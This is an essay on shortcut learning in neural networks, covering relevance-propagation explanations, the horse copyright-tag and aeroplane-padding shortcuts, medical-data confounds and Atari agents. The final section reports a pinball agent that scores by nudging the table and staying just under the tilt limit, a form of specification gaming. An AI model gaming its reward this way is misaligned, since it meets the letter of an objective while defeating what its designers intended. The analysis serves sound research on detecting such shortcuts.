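Another of Goldman's examples shows that not every mistake counts against a claim to knowledge. Oscar sees a dachshund and believes it is a dog. He would also mistake a wolf for a dog, but that hardly shows he doesn't know the dachshund is one, because a wolf would look quite different to him. Likewise, a detector that mistakes bison for cows might still have a good way of recognising a black and white dairy cow. An error on one photograph casts doubt on a correct answer to another only if the detector reached both in much the same way. Explanation methods could help determine whether it did, since we can't learn from a list of errors which features produced them.

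### Who decides which cases count

Goldman did not settle which alternatives are relevant. He asked whether a fake barn would be a serious possibility for Henry if the only fakes were in Sweden, or if Sweden had once had a single fake and now had none. One view is that Henry's circumstances determine a correct answer. Another is that "know" is too vague for that, and that different speakers have different alternatives in mind. Goldman was attracted to the second view but stayed officially neutral.

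We can usually say what we want a machine to do. Once we have said which photographs a cow detector should handle, it is a matter of fact whether looking for grass works on them. So a correct answer is coincidental, relative to a given range of cases, if the strategy that produced it would often fail elsewhere in that range and the answer was right because of which cases happened to come up.

We can't always work out from the training data what the range should be. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to classify the pictures by position. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the researchers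 changed the positions, it did no better than chance.

A network could also have solved the original task by shape, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. No test with the same arrangement could distinguish these rules. People expect the network to use shape, but Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder" and that the network could not have inferred it from the training pictures. They suggest testing models on data that differ systematically from the training data, but someone has to choose the differences.

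### Whether a shortcut is a sound inference

One might object that relying on grass to detect cows is not a mistake, because grass was excellent evidence of a cow in the detector's training photographs. A statistician who had seen only those photographs might have come to the same conclusion. People also use the background as evidence. Geirhos and colleagues note that we recognise objects faster where we expect them, although we cope much better than networks do when the usual background is missing.

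I think much of this objection is right. The detector learned what its training rewarded, and calling its answers coincidental doesn't mean its statistics are bad. If grass always came with a cow in every photograph it would ever be shown, nothing would be wrong with its rule. A smoke alarm responds to smoke rather than fire, so burnt toast sets it off, but it is reliable enough for most kitchens.

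A shortcut can be inadequate even for cases like those in its training data. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token that appeared on the scans, and some hospitals had more pneumonia than others. Knowing the hospital is a reasonable way to estimate how likely pneumonia is, but it doesn't help a doctor tell which of two patients at one of those hospitals is ill, because the token is the same on both scans.

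### Features that people cannot interpret

Grass and metal tokens are easy to recognise once pointed out, but networks can also use features that mean nothing to us. Researchers discovered some of these through adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network give the wrong answer.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes errors on adversarial examples to "non-robust features". These are patterns in the data that predict the right answer well, but small changes to an image can disrupt them and people can't make sense of them.

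Ilyas and colleagues tested this by altering photographs until a network misclassified them. For example, they would alter a photograph of a dog until the network classified it as a cat, then label it "cat", even though it still looked like a dog to people. They trained new networks entirely on images labelled this way, and the networks did well on ordinary photographs they hadn't seen before. The networks must have learned something that real cats and altered dogs have in common. When the researchers instead removed non-robust features from the training images, networks became harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs.

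So these features aren't just accidents of particular training images. A strategy that uses them can be reliable on ordinary photographs but very unreliable on photographs an attacker has altered. Whether we call its successes coincidental depends on whether the system has to deal with attackers.

Other researchers have qualified this account. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples exploit blind spots in one particular model and don't use non-robust features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes non-robust features that are mixed up with patterns people would recognise from those that are artefacts of a dataset. Features of the first kind may be easier to interpret than they look.

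In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), Cameron Buckner asks whether we would use these features ourselves if we could recognise them. His subtitle calls for a theory of artefacts in deep learning. An artefact is roughly a pattern that comes from how an image was made or processed rather than from the thing it shows. I don't see why we would refuse to use a fine pattern in a cow's coat that a network could detect but our eyes can't resolve, though we would be much less happy with a trace left by the farm's camera.

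Artefacts can be good evidence, though. Doctors checking for gallstones with ultrasound look for a dark shadow behind the stone. The stone casts this shadow by blocking the sound, so it shows up wherever anyone does the scan, even though nothing in the body is dark at that point. The metal token on the X-rays has no such connection with pneumonia. Calling a feature an artefact therefore doesn't settle whether relying on it is a shortcut.

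### Strange strategies and unfair tests

A model can be competent even if its strategy is strange to us. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) criticise what they call mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model lacks real competence if it solves a problem differently from people. They say a language model that learned a general method for addition that no person uses would be competent at addition because, unlike a lookup table, it could handle new sums.

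Millière and Rathkopf also discuss the opposite of coincidental success, where a system has an ability but fails the test for an unrelated reason. They cite an experiment by Hu and Frank on whether language models are sensitive to grammar. Researchers can ask a model which is better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or they can check which sentence the model treats as more probable. The second method often gives better results, since the first also requires the model to answer questions about grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about false belief tests, where a model may be unable to answer in the required format and yet assign a higher probability to the right answer.

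Comparisons with people can also be unfair in other ways. In one study, people did better than language models on complicated nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a related bias, which Buckner calls "anthropofabulation". We might demand nearly perfect grammar from a network before crediting it with human-like competence, while excusing people's mistakes.

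This reasoning could excuse any failure, so Millière and Rathkopf limit it to failures caused by parts of the system that don't contribute to its successes. The grass detector fails on the beach because of the same rule that makes it succeed on the farm, so we can't excuse its failure by saying that it really can recognise cows and sand merely interferes. In a large network, it may be hard to tell which kind of failure has occurred, and they think the most direct way to find out is to look inside.

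### The standard that explanations need

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) also recommends using explanations to judge whether a model's strategy is valid. An explanation can show what the model used, but we need to know something about the task to judge whether the model should have used it.

Whether a relevance map reveals a shortcut depends on what we want the program to do. A map that highlights the grass reveals a shortcut if we want the cow detector to find cows, but it would be reassuring if we wanted the same program to find grazing land. Lapuschkin and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a program scores at pinball by nudging the table. They call this a rational choice if only the score matters, though it would probably fail on a real machine.

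How people do the task isn't always the right standard either. Geirhos and colleagues point out that in medicine we may want a system to do better than people. Suppose a map of a lung scan highlights a patch of tissue that looks normal to radiologists. The network may have found an early sign of disease, or it may have picked up a trace of the scanner that one hospital uses for its sickest patients. The map would look the same in both cases. To tell which it was, doctors would have to scan patients on other machines and see who became ill. If the patch kept predicting illness, they would have good reason to take it seriously, even before anyone could say what it was.

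## Relevance maps and the shortcuts they found in image classifiers

Researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, to find several of the best-known shortcuts in image classifiers. LRP takes the score a network gives an answer and passes it backwards, layer by layer, until the whole score is divided among the pixels.

### How LRP divides a score

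To classify a picture, a network first runs forwards. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, and in many networks it then applies a function called ReLU, which keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero. The last layer gives a score for each class, such as "horse".

LRP then runs backwards, using the numbers from the forward pass. The output unit starts with relevance equal to its score. Each unit j divides its relevance R_j among the units i that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. If z_ij is the contribution of unit i to unit j (usually the activity of i times the weight between them), the relevance of unit i is

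R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i z_ij) R_j.

The fraction is unit i's share of the total input to unit j, and the outer sum adds up the relevance that i receives from all the units above it. The shares at each unit add up to 1, so every layer has the same total relevance, and the pixel scores add up to the network's output. Researchers call this property conservation.

A network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output is small enough to work through by hand:

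- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- output = h₁ + 2h₂

If x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, then h₁ = 3, h₂ = 1, and the output is 3 + 2 = 5. The relevances of h₁ and h₂ are their contributions to the output, 3 and 2. The inputs contributed 2 and 1 to h₁, so they receive 2 and 1 of its relevance. They contributed 2 and −1 to h₂, which add up to 1, so their shares are 2/1 and −1/1. Since h₂ has a relevance of 2, they receive 4 and −2.

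Another version of LRP counts only positive contributions. It gives the same result at h₁, but at h₂ it assigns all the relevance to the first input because the second input's contribution is negative.

| Rule | Input | From h₁ | From h₂ | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | x₁ | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Basic | x₂ | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Positive part | x₁ | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Positive part | x₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

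Both pairs of scores add up to 5, but the second input's score is negative under the basic rule and positive under the positive-part rule. Conservation therefore gives no reason to prefer either rule. Removing x₂ by setting it to 0 raises the output from 5 to 6, which matches the basic rule's score of −1. But setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output from 5 to 1, a fall of 4, which matches the positive-part rule's score and not the basic rule's 6. So neither rule predicts the effect of both removals, even in a network this small.

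Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, describe a family of rules that weight positive contributions by α and negative ones by β, where α − β = 1. The positive-part rule has α = 1 and β = 0. They favour α = 2 and β = 1 for many networks, partly because it gives "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps", and say that no single rule suits every model. A sharp map is easier to read but not necessarily more accurate. Researchers have also disputed the choice of rule on mathematical grounds.

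An older method, sensitivity analysis, measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. In the small network, the output rises by 3 for each unit of x₁ and falls by 1 for each unit of x₂. Squaring these gives sensitivity scores of 9 and 1, whose sum is unrelated to the output of 5. In a photograph of a scooter, sensitivity analysis highlights parts of the empty street, because drawing something like a motorbike there would raise the scooter score. LRP mostly highlights the scooter. Samek and colleagues also report a test on photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. When researchers disturbed the regions that each method ranked highest, the classifier's score fell faster with LRP's ranking. This is good evidence that LRP usually picks out regions that matter, though an average over many photographs doesn't guarantee that any particular map is right.

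### The tag on the horses

Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP to compare two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that measures edge patterns across a picture, summarises them statistically, and adds up weighted evidence for each class. The other was a neural network trained first on ImageNet and then on PASCAL photographs.

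They scored both by average precision. The classifier ranks all the test photographs by its confidence that they show, say, a horse. Average precision is high if the photographs that do show horses are near the top, and 100% if they all rank above the rest.

| Class | Fisher vector classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% |
| Aeroplane | 79.08% | 88.08% |
| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% |
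| Dog | 42.28% | 76.17% |
| Mean of all 20 classes | 59.99% | 72.12% |

The two classifiers' relevance maps for horses were very different, although these scores gave no reason to worry about horses and someone looking for trouble would probably start with the dogs. The neural network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, while many of the Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted the bottom left corner of the photograph, where there was a small copyright tag. About 20% of the horse photographs had such a tag because they came from the same online collection of horse pictures.

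The tag had gone unnoticed for almost a decade. Researchers found it by looking through relevance maps by hand, so in this case the explanations did reveal the shortcut. People could have spotted the tag in the photographs, but they tend to focus on the horse when checking a picture of one.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested what the maps suggested by editing the tag out of a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. They also added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, in which the Fisher vector classifier had correctly detected no horse, and it now detected one. This second test is much like Pfungst getting Hans to tap 14 for 3 plus 4, since the researchers used the cue to produce a wrong answer they had chosen beforehand.

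The tag can't explain the whole score, though. A classifier that recognised only the tag and ranked all the other photographs at random would put the tagged fifth of the horses at the top, but its average precision would be under 30% because few of the remaining photographs show horses. To reach 80%, the Fisher vector classifier must have ranked most of the untagged horses highly too. Unlike Hans, who was almost helpless without his cue, it had other ways of finding horses, some better than others.

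Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons why only one of the classifiers learned to use the tag. The Fisher vector classifier summarises several parts of the picture separately, which makes it easy to learn that something in one corner matters. The neural network had also been trained on many more animals in ImageNet, including zebras and sorrel horses, so it already had features that worked on horses.

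### Boats without water

The Fisher vector classifier's maps for boats highlighted the water in the lower half of the picture. The boats themselves often had negative relevance, apparently because they hid some of the water. When the researchers gave both classifiers a picture of a shipwreck on land, the neural network still found evidence for a boat in the outline of the wreck. The Fisher vector classifier found strong evidence against a boat and labelled the picture "aeroplane".

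To measure this kind of reliance over a whole class, Lapuschkin and colleagues used the boxes that people had drawn around the objects in the photographs. They divided the average positive relevance of the pixels outside the box by the average inside it:

μ = (mean positive relevance outside) / (mean positive relevance inside).

A high μ means that the classifier relies heavily on the background. The neural network had a lower μ than the Fisher vector classifier for most classes. The exceptions were mostly indoor objects such as chairs, sofas and dining tables. These often appear in the same photographs, so a pixel counted as background for a chair may well belong to a table.

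Whether water counts as a shortcut depends on the classifier's purpose, as with grass for the cow detector. The copyright tag is more clearly a shortcut because it doesn't help identify horses outside this collection.

### Sorting thousands of maps

Looking at maps one at a time is slow, and a person may miss a pattern that appears in only a few of them. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar maps together so that someone can look at a few from each group. It works as follows:

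1. Compute a relevance map for every photograph in a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size. The researchers used a grid of 20 by 20.
3. Link each map to the few maps most similar to it, and record the links in a table W, with 1 for a linked pair and 0 for any other pair.
4. Compute L = D − W, where D is a table with each map's number of links on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
5. Find the eigenvalues of L, which are numbers that reveal how the links are arranged, and put them in order of size.
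6. Look for a sudden jump between one eigenvalue and the next. The number of eigenvalues before the jump suggests how many groups there are.

For example, suppose four maps have links only between maps 1 and 2 and between maps 3 and 4. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, with two zeros because there are two separate groups. If we also link maps 2 and 3, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.59, 2 and 3.41. Only one is zero because all the maps are now connected, but the second is still fairly small, which suggests two loosely joined groups. Real maps usually resemble this second case. The researchers also rescaled L to compare classes of different sizes.

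Applied to the Fisher vector classifier's maps for horses, SpRAy revealed four strategies:

- recognising a horse and rider
- recognising the tag in upright photographs
- recognising hurdles and other things found at riding competitions
- recognising the tag in wide photographs

Two of these are the same strategy, separated because SpRAy compares where the relevance falls and the tag's position changes with the shape of the photograph. SpRAy also can't identify a tag or a hurdle, so a person has to look at the photographs and say what each group has in common. Grouping the photographs themselves, instead of their relevance maps, didn't reveal the tag because it mostly sorted them by scenery and colour.

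Relevance maps can help when test results are misleading. Both classifiers did better on horse photographs with hurdles in them, but their maps suggest that only the Fisher vector classifier relied on the hurdles. Its maps highlighted the hurdle, while the neural network's maps highlighted the jumping horse and the rider's knees. The neural network was good at recognising horses from the front, and photographers tend to take jumping horses from that angle, which could explain its better results. Editing out the hurdles, as with the tag, would test this more directly.

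SpRAy is best at finding a strategy that a classifier uses on some photographs of a class but not on others. If every photograph of a cow had grass at the bottom, and a classifier always relied on the grass, the maps could all fall into one group. The neural network's maps for horses did form a single group, so it probably had no special strategy for a few of the photographs. But the grouping alone couldn't show that the strategy it used was good.

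### The borders of the aeroplanes

The researchers already knew about the tag when they tried SpRAy on the horses, so finding it again was mainly a check that the method worked. SpRAy's new discovery was a small group of aeroplane maps that highlighted the top and bottom edges of the picture. Lapuschkin and colleagues had earlier looked through the neural network's maps for all 20 classes without noticing anything wrong.

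The network needed square pictures, but most photographs are wider than they are tall, so the researchers had filled the space above and below these by repeating their edge pixels. An aeroplane in flight usually has plain sky above and below it, so these strips came out plain blue. The network had learned that plain strips suggest an aeroplane. The researchers' padding had created this shortcut, and because they padded the test photographs the same way, the test score couldn't reveal it.

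To check, they made the aeroplane photographs square in several other ways and measured the average change in the network's aeroplane score. Filling the strips with random noise lowered the score the most, followed by filling them with a random plain colour and then by cropping the photograph to a square. Filling the strips with sky blue had the smallest effect, and in two of their examples it raised the score slightly.

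The researchers also tried photographs without aeroplanes, and adding plain strips of a suitable colour raised the network's aeroplane score for them. This is stronger evidence than the noise result, since noise might lower a network's score for almost anything. The strips had a larger effect on about 3,800 wide photographs, which needed them at the top and bottom, than on about 900 tall ones, which needed them at the sides. This fits the maps, which had highlighted the top and bottom edges much more than the sides.

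Adding noise to the strips left the highlighted areas in the middle of the map almost unchanged, so the network didn't depend mainly on the strips. By the measure μ, it also used little background to classify aeroplanes. A shortcut like this could do little harm for years and then cause false alarms if someone pointed a camera at an empty sky.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also used LRP and SpRAy on programs that play video games, where it is harder to say which strategies are valid.

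### Finding shortcuts in larger collections and removing them

A person can look at the eigenvalues for each of PASCAL's 20 classes, but ImageNet has far too many classes for that. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) extended SpRAy by scoring each class on how clearly its maps fall into separate groups. The score is high if maps in the same group are very similar and the groups are far apart. Researchers can then start with the highest-scoring classes.

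This approach uses the explanations to search for shortcuts, so nobody has to guess them beforehand. But a high score only means that the classifier treats some photographs of a class differently from others. Anders and colleagues point out that deciding whether an unusual feature is a shortcut often takes expert knowledge. They applied their methods to ImageNet, to a collection of faces and to pictures of skin lesions.

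They also propose two ways to remove a known shortcut. One is to add the feature to pictures of other classes and continue training. If cars and dogs have copyright tags as often as horses do, the tag no longer predicts a horse. This also keeps the tagged photographs, which may contain other useful information.

The other way leaves the weights alone and changes the signals inside the network. The researchers compare the network's activity on pictures with and without the feature, and find a direction v, of length 1, that separates them. They then replace each pattern of activity x with

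x′ = x − v(v·x) + v(v·z),

where z is the average activity on pictures without the feature. For example, suppose a layer has only two units and the first one detects tags, so v = (1, 0). If x = (4, 3) and z = (0.5, 2), then x′ = (0.5, 3). The first number is now what it would typically be without a tag, and the second is unchanged. The method assumes that the network keeps the tag separate from everything it needs to recognise horses. If the first unit also responded to manes, the correction would remove some of that information as well.

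Anders and colleagues report that their methods greatly reduced the classifiers' reliance on the shortcuts they targeted, though the repaired classifiers may have others.

Some later papers use the name Clever Hans without reporting a new discovery. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) uses the PASCAL horses to demonstrate maps that also show how certain the explanation is. The maps highlighted the watermark with high certainty, but the researchers already knew it was there, so the result only illustrates the method. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) comes closer to a real search. Its researchers looked through PASCAL and another collection, COCO, for photographs that a model had classified confidently but on the wrong basis. They also showed pictures in which the same misleading features caused the model to detect an object that wasn't there.

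### Models trained without labels

The classifiers discussed so far learned from photographs that people had labelled. In unsupervised learning, a model learns from unlabelled data, for example by training to recognise that two altered images are copies of the same picture. This produces a representation, a list of numbers describing each picture, which engineers can use to train classifiers for many tasks. A shortcut in the representation can therefore spread to all of those classifiers.

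*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) looked for shortcuts in unsupervised models that pick out unusual pictures, such as a photo of a defective product. It compared relevance maps with outlines that people had drawn around the real anomalies. Every model it tested sometimes gave the right answer because of something outside the outline. The maps revealed these cases only because they could be compared with the outlines.

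Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) studied a wider range of models in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*. In one experiment, they combined two collections of chest X-rays: a large American one with no COVID-19 cases, and a smaller, more varied one from GitHub with both positive and negative cases. They trained a classifier on the representation produced by PubMedCLIP, a model that had learned to match medical images with text.

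The classifier was 88.6% accurate, with positive and negative cases weighted equally. But it did much worse on the GitHub X-rays, where it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 negative cases. It made no mistakes on the 45 X-rays from the American collection. A hospital would be more likely to see varied X-rays like those from GitHub.

To find out why, Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP, a version of LRP that explains why a model treats two pictures as similar. The similarity score is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two pictures' representations, and BiLRP divides this score among pairs of regions, one from each picture. For pairs of X-rays from patients with COVID-19, it highlighted written annotations on both images. Other GitHub X-rays could have similar writing whether or not the patient was ill, which would explain the false alarms.

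Anyone who compared the two sources could see without the maps that the classifier did badly on one of them. The maps then suggested a reason. But Kauffmann and colleagues rightly say that BiLRP would work even if nobody had recorded where the X-rays came from. A doctor looking at the maps could have become suspicious of the writing without knowing about the 40%.

They also tested three general-purpose models on photographs of trucks and fish. CLIP, which learned to match pictures with text from the internet, relied on a logo in the corner of some garbage truck photographs. According to Kauffmann and colleagues, Anders and colleagues had already found that classifiers trained on labels relied on this logo. SimCLR and BarlowTwins, which learned by comparing altered copies of pictures, relied on the truck itself. In the fish photographs, all three models responded to the people in the picture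 and hardly at all to the fish.

The researchers checked both findings by changing the test. They put the logo on every truck photograph, so it no longer distinguished garbage trucks from other trucks. For the fish, they kept only photographs with people in them and rebalanced the classes.

| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on all | Fish, original | Fish, only photographs with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
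| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| BarlowTwins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained on labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The truck result is convincing. The logo lowered CLIP's score by 4.5 percentage points and hardly affected the other models, which is consistent with the maps. When the researchers removed the parts of an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text, CLIP scored 85.0% even with the logo on every truck. The fish result is less clear, because photographs with people in them may be harder to classify. The model trained on labels also lost 2 points on them. This difficulty could account for more than half of SimCLR's loss of 3.6 points, but for much less of BarlowTwins's loss of 7.5.

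The paper's best example of an explanation revealing a new problem comes from factory inspection. A simple model called D2Neighbors rates a product by how much its picture differs, pixel by pixel, from pictures of good products. It achieved a surprisingly high F1 score of 0.92 on five kinds of product. F1 combines missed defects and false alarms into one number, where 1 is perfect.

The ordinary relevance maps were mostly reassuring because they highlighted the defects, but they also gave some relevance to the background. Kauffmann and colleagues then broke the relevance down by frequency as well as by pixel. High frequencies are fine detail, such as sharp changes from one pixel to the next, and low frequencies are broad areas of light and dark. Most of the unexplained relevance came from high frequencies.

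This suggested that the model would get worse if the fine detail disappeared. The researchers tested this by shrinking the pictures with a better method, which smooths neighbouring pixels. The pictures looked better, but the model's F1 score fell to 0.80 and the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%. When they blurred all the pictures first, the model scored 0.94 with the old shrinking method and 0.93 with the new one. A pixel map could not have shown the problem nearly as clearly, because the fine detail was spread over the whole picture.

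### Silence in medical recordings

Researchers have also found shortcuts in medical classifiers without explanation methods, by removing the part of the input that should matter. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, describe a study in which covering the lungs in chest X-rays did not affect how well some models detected COVID-19. In another, a classifier detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from only the silent parts of Pitt corpus recordings. With no speech to work with, the classifier was probably using something about how the recordings were made.

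Jouaiti and Ma looked for the same problem in five other collections of speech. They trained classifiers on the full recordings, on only the first second, and on only the parts where a program detected no speech. In most of the collections, the first second usually contained no speech from the patient. One collection, UCLASS, included only people who stutter, so the classifier had to say where each recording was made instead of who was ill. These are the F1 scores for one of the three ways they described the sound:

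| Collection | What the classifier had to identify | Full recording | First second | No speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria, a speech disorder | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Neurovoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| UCLASS | Where the recording was made | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

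The TORGO result is worrying because the classifier did slightly better without speech than with it. Reducing the background noise lowered its score on the silent parts from 0.90 to 0.71, which suggests that some of the useful information was in the noise. But TORGO has only 15 speakers, about three of whom were in the test, so the scores could change a lot with different speakers. Dysarthria can also affect breathing, and some of that may be audible between words.

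The other results are more mixed than the paper's summary suggests. For MDVR-KCL, the classifier did much worse without speech. For DAIC-WOZ, the three scores are equal, but about three quarters of the people in the collection were not depressed. A classifier that always answered "not depressed" would score about 0.66, so the classifier may not have learned much from the speech or the silence. The Neurovoz result is more troubling. The dataset's creators report recording everyone with the same equipment in the same conditions, yet the classifier still scored 0.65 on the silent parts.

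Jouaiti and Ma used an explanation method only after these tests, and only for TORGO. They calculated Shapley values, which estimate each feature's contribution by averaging the effect of adding it to different combinations of the others. The most important features were related to loudness, which depends partly on how close the speaker is to the microphone. Loudness seemed a likely shortcut, so they adjusted the recordings to the same overall loudness and trained new classifiers.

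The new classifiers scored slightly higher, rising from 0.82 to 0.83 on full recordings and from 0.90 to 0.92 on silence, which suggests that differences in loudness weren't essential. The original classifier might still have relied on loudness, because a classifier trained on adjusted recordings can learn to use something else. Deleting the tag from a horse photograph was a cleaner test because the researchers gave the edited picture to the same classifier. The Shapley values identified a plausible shortcut in TORGO, but they didn't explain why the silence was so informative.

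## Reading strategy into game-playing agents

Lapuschkin and colleagues used relevance maps to expose shortcuts in image classifiers, and also for the harder task of showing that a success was genuine. They studied networks that play Atari 2600 video games and concluded that one had learned a real strategy for Breakout. Other researchers have since tested similar conclusions by changing the games, with mixed results.

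### How the agents learn

An agent is a program that chooses actions. In reinforcement learning, it plays, receives rewards such as points, and adjusts its weights to get more of them, without anyone labeling the right actions.

Lapuschkin and colleagues used a deep Q-network (DQN), a design that Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues made famous in 2015. The network takes in the last four frames of the game, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. For each possible action, it outputs a Q-value, an estimate of the total future reward if the agent takes that action now. The agent picks the action with the highest Q-value, except that 10% of the time it acts at random.

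Training pushes the Q-value of each action towards

r + γ max Q(next situation, next action),

where r is the immediate reward and the second term is the best Q-value in the next situation, multiplied by a number γ slightly below 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the best action in some situation has a Q-value of 10. An action that leads there without earning any points itself will come to have a Q-value of 9. An action one step earlier will have 8.1, and one that comes ten steps before the situation will have about 3.5.

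A deep Q-network (DQN) can learn to take actions that lead to rewards much later without looking ahead during play. It only processes the current frames and outputs its learned estimate of each action's value.

### The tunnel in Breakout

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Hitting a brick removes it and earns points. An efficient strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall, so that the ball bounces around above the wall and hits bricks with no help from the player. Mnih and colleagues had already seen their agent do this, and Lapuschkin and colleagues wanted to know how the behaviour developed.

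They trained six networks and saved each one at 200 stages, or epochs, 100,000 weight updates apart. They then had a fully trained network play and showed the same 500 frames of its game to every saved version. An early version would have lost the ball long before making a tunnel, so they couldn't use its own games to see how it responded to one.

For each frame, they used LRP to divide the highest Q-value among the pixels. They then calculated the relative relevance of the ball, the paddle and the tunnel:

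relative relevance = (relevance on object / relevance in frame) × (area of frame / area of object).

Relative relevance is an object's share of the relevance divided by its share of the frame. If the ball covered 0.5% of the frame and received 10% of the relevance, its relative relevance would be 20. An object that received relevance in proportion to its size would score 1.

The ball's relative relevance rose first, before the networks could play even moderately well, and the paddle's rose a few epochs later. After roughly 40 to 50 epochs, relevance began to shift to the tunnel, which the researchers defined as the cleared parts of the leftmost and rightmost columns. The shift levelled off at around epoch 80. This order makes sense, because losing the ball hurts the player immediately, while a tunnel helps only after many moves.

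A smaller network with only one decision-making layer gives some support to this reading. It learned to follow the ball and returned it about three times out of four, but its relevance never moved to the tunnel. LRP therefore doesn't produce the rise for every network after enough training.

Maps from single games gave a similar impression. Once there was a tunnel, relevance stayed on the area above the wall even while the ball was below it. Lapuschkin and colleagues interpreted this as a strategy of keeping the ball there, and wrote that the agent's play showed an appropriate "understanding" of the game.

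### Reasons to doubt the Breakout maps

Lapuschkin and colleagues also report behaviour that is hard to reconcile with understanding. When the agent lost a ball late in the game, it sometimes stopped playing. In one game, it moved the paddle to the right-hand edge, missed the ball, and kept choosing to move right. Because the paddle could go no further, the picture stayed the same and the network kept choosing the same action. The agent had to press "fire" to get a new ball. It did this at the start of a game, but now did so only if a random action happened to be "fire".

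They suggest that perhaps the only intelligence here is in the design of the training, since reinforcement learning encourages delayed gratification. That seems too strong. The designers supplied a way to credit early moves with later rewards, but they didn't supply the tunnel strategy. The stall is good evidence that the agent doesn't understand the game as a whole, but an agent could be skilled at hitting a tunnel without knowing how to get a new ball.

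A more basic problem is that the maps explain a Q-value, not a choice between actions. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the Q-values of different actions are usually very close, except when a falling ball reaches the height at which the agent has to act. Suppose "left" has a Q-value of 5.0 and "right" has 4.9. LRP divides up the whole 5.0, although the choice depended only on the difference of 0.1. A tunnel helps the agent whichever way the paddle moves next, so it could raise both Q-values and receive a lot of relevance without affecting the move.

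The choice of method also matters. Lapuschkin and colleagues repeated the study with sensitivity analysis, which is based only on small changes to pixels. The resulting gradient maps gave the tunnel no weight in any of the six networks. The researchers see this as a weakness of the gradient maps, and they may be right, because filling a tunnel with bricks is a large change that a measure of small changes could miss.

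But the usual LRP rules could not highlight the tunnel, because cleared bricks leave black pixels with a value of zero, and those rules give such pixels no relevance. In the first layer, the researchers instead used a rule that ignores brightness and divides relevance according to the squares of the weights. Each filter in that layer covers 8 by 8 pixels, so some of the relevance on the tunnel may have come from the bricks beside it. Filling in the tunnel and checking whether the paddle moved differently would have been more convincing than either kind of map.

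### The pinball agent

Another of their agents learned to play Video Pinball without using the flippers, the small bats that stop the ball from falling out at the bottom. It steered the ball by nudging the table. It first sent the ball through a passage at the top right four times, which earned an extra ball. It then moved the ball to a passage at the top left and bounced it through indefinitely, scoring each time. The game penalizes too much nudging as a "tilt", but the agent stayed within the limit.

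The relevance maps never highlighted the flippers. Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that one game with the maps makes it obvious that the agent wasn't relying on the flippers, while someone watching without the maps would need many more games to notice. But a record of the agent's button presses would probably have revealed this just as quickly.

The maps are more informative about how the agent switches sides. While the ball was going through the right-hand passage, they highlighted icons at the bottom of the screen that change with each pass. After the fourth pass, the highlighting moved from the icons to the left-hand passage. This suggests that the agent was using the icons to keep count. Researchers could test that by changing the icons early and seeing whether the agent switched sides too soon.

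Lapuschkin and colleagues ask whether the agent is cheating. They note that people often have unwritten agreements about fair play, which an agent trained only on the score has no incentive to follow. They also point out that the strategy could stop working if the game is updated.

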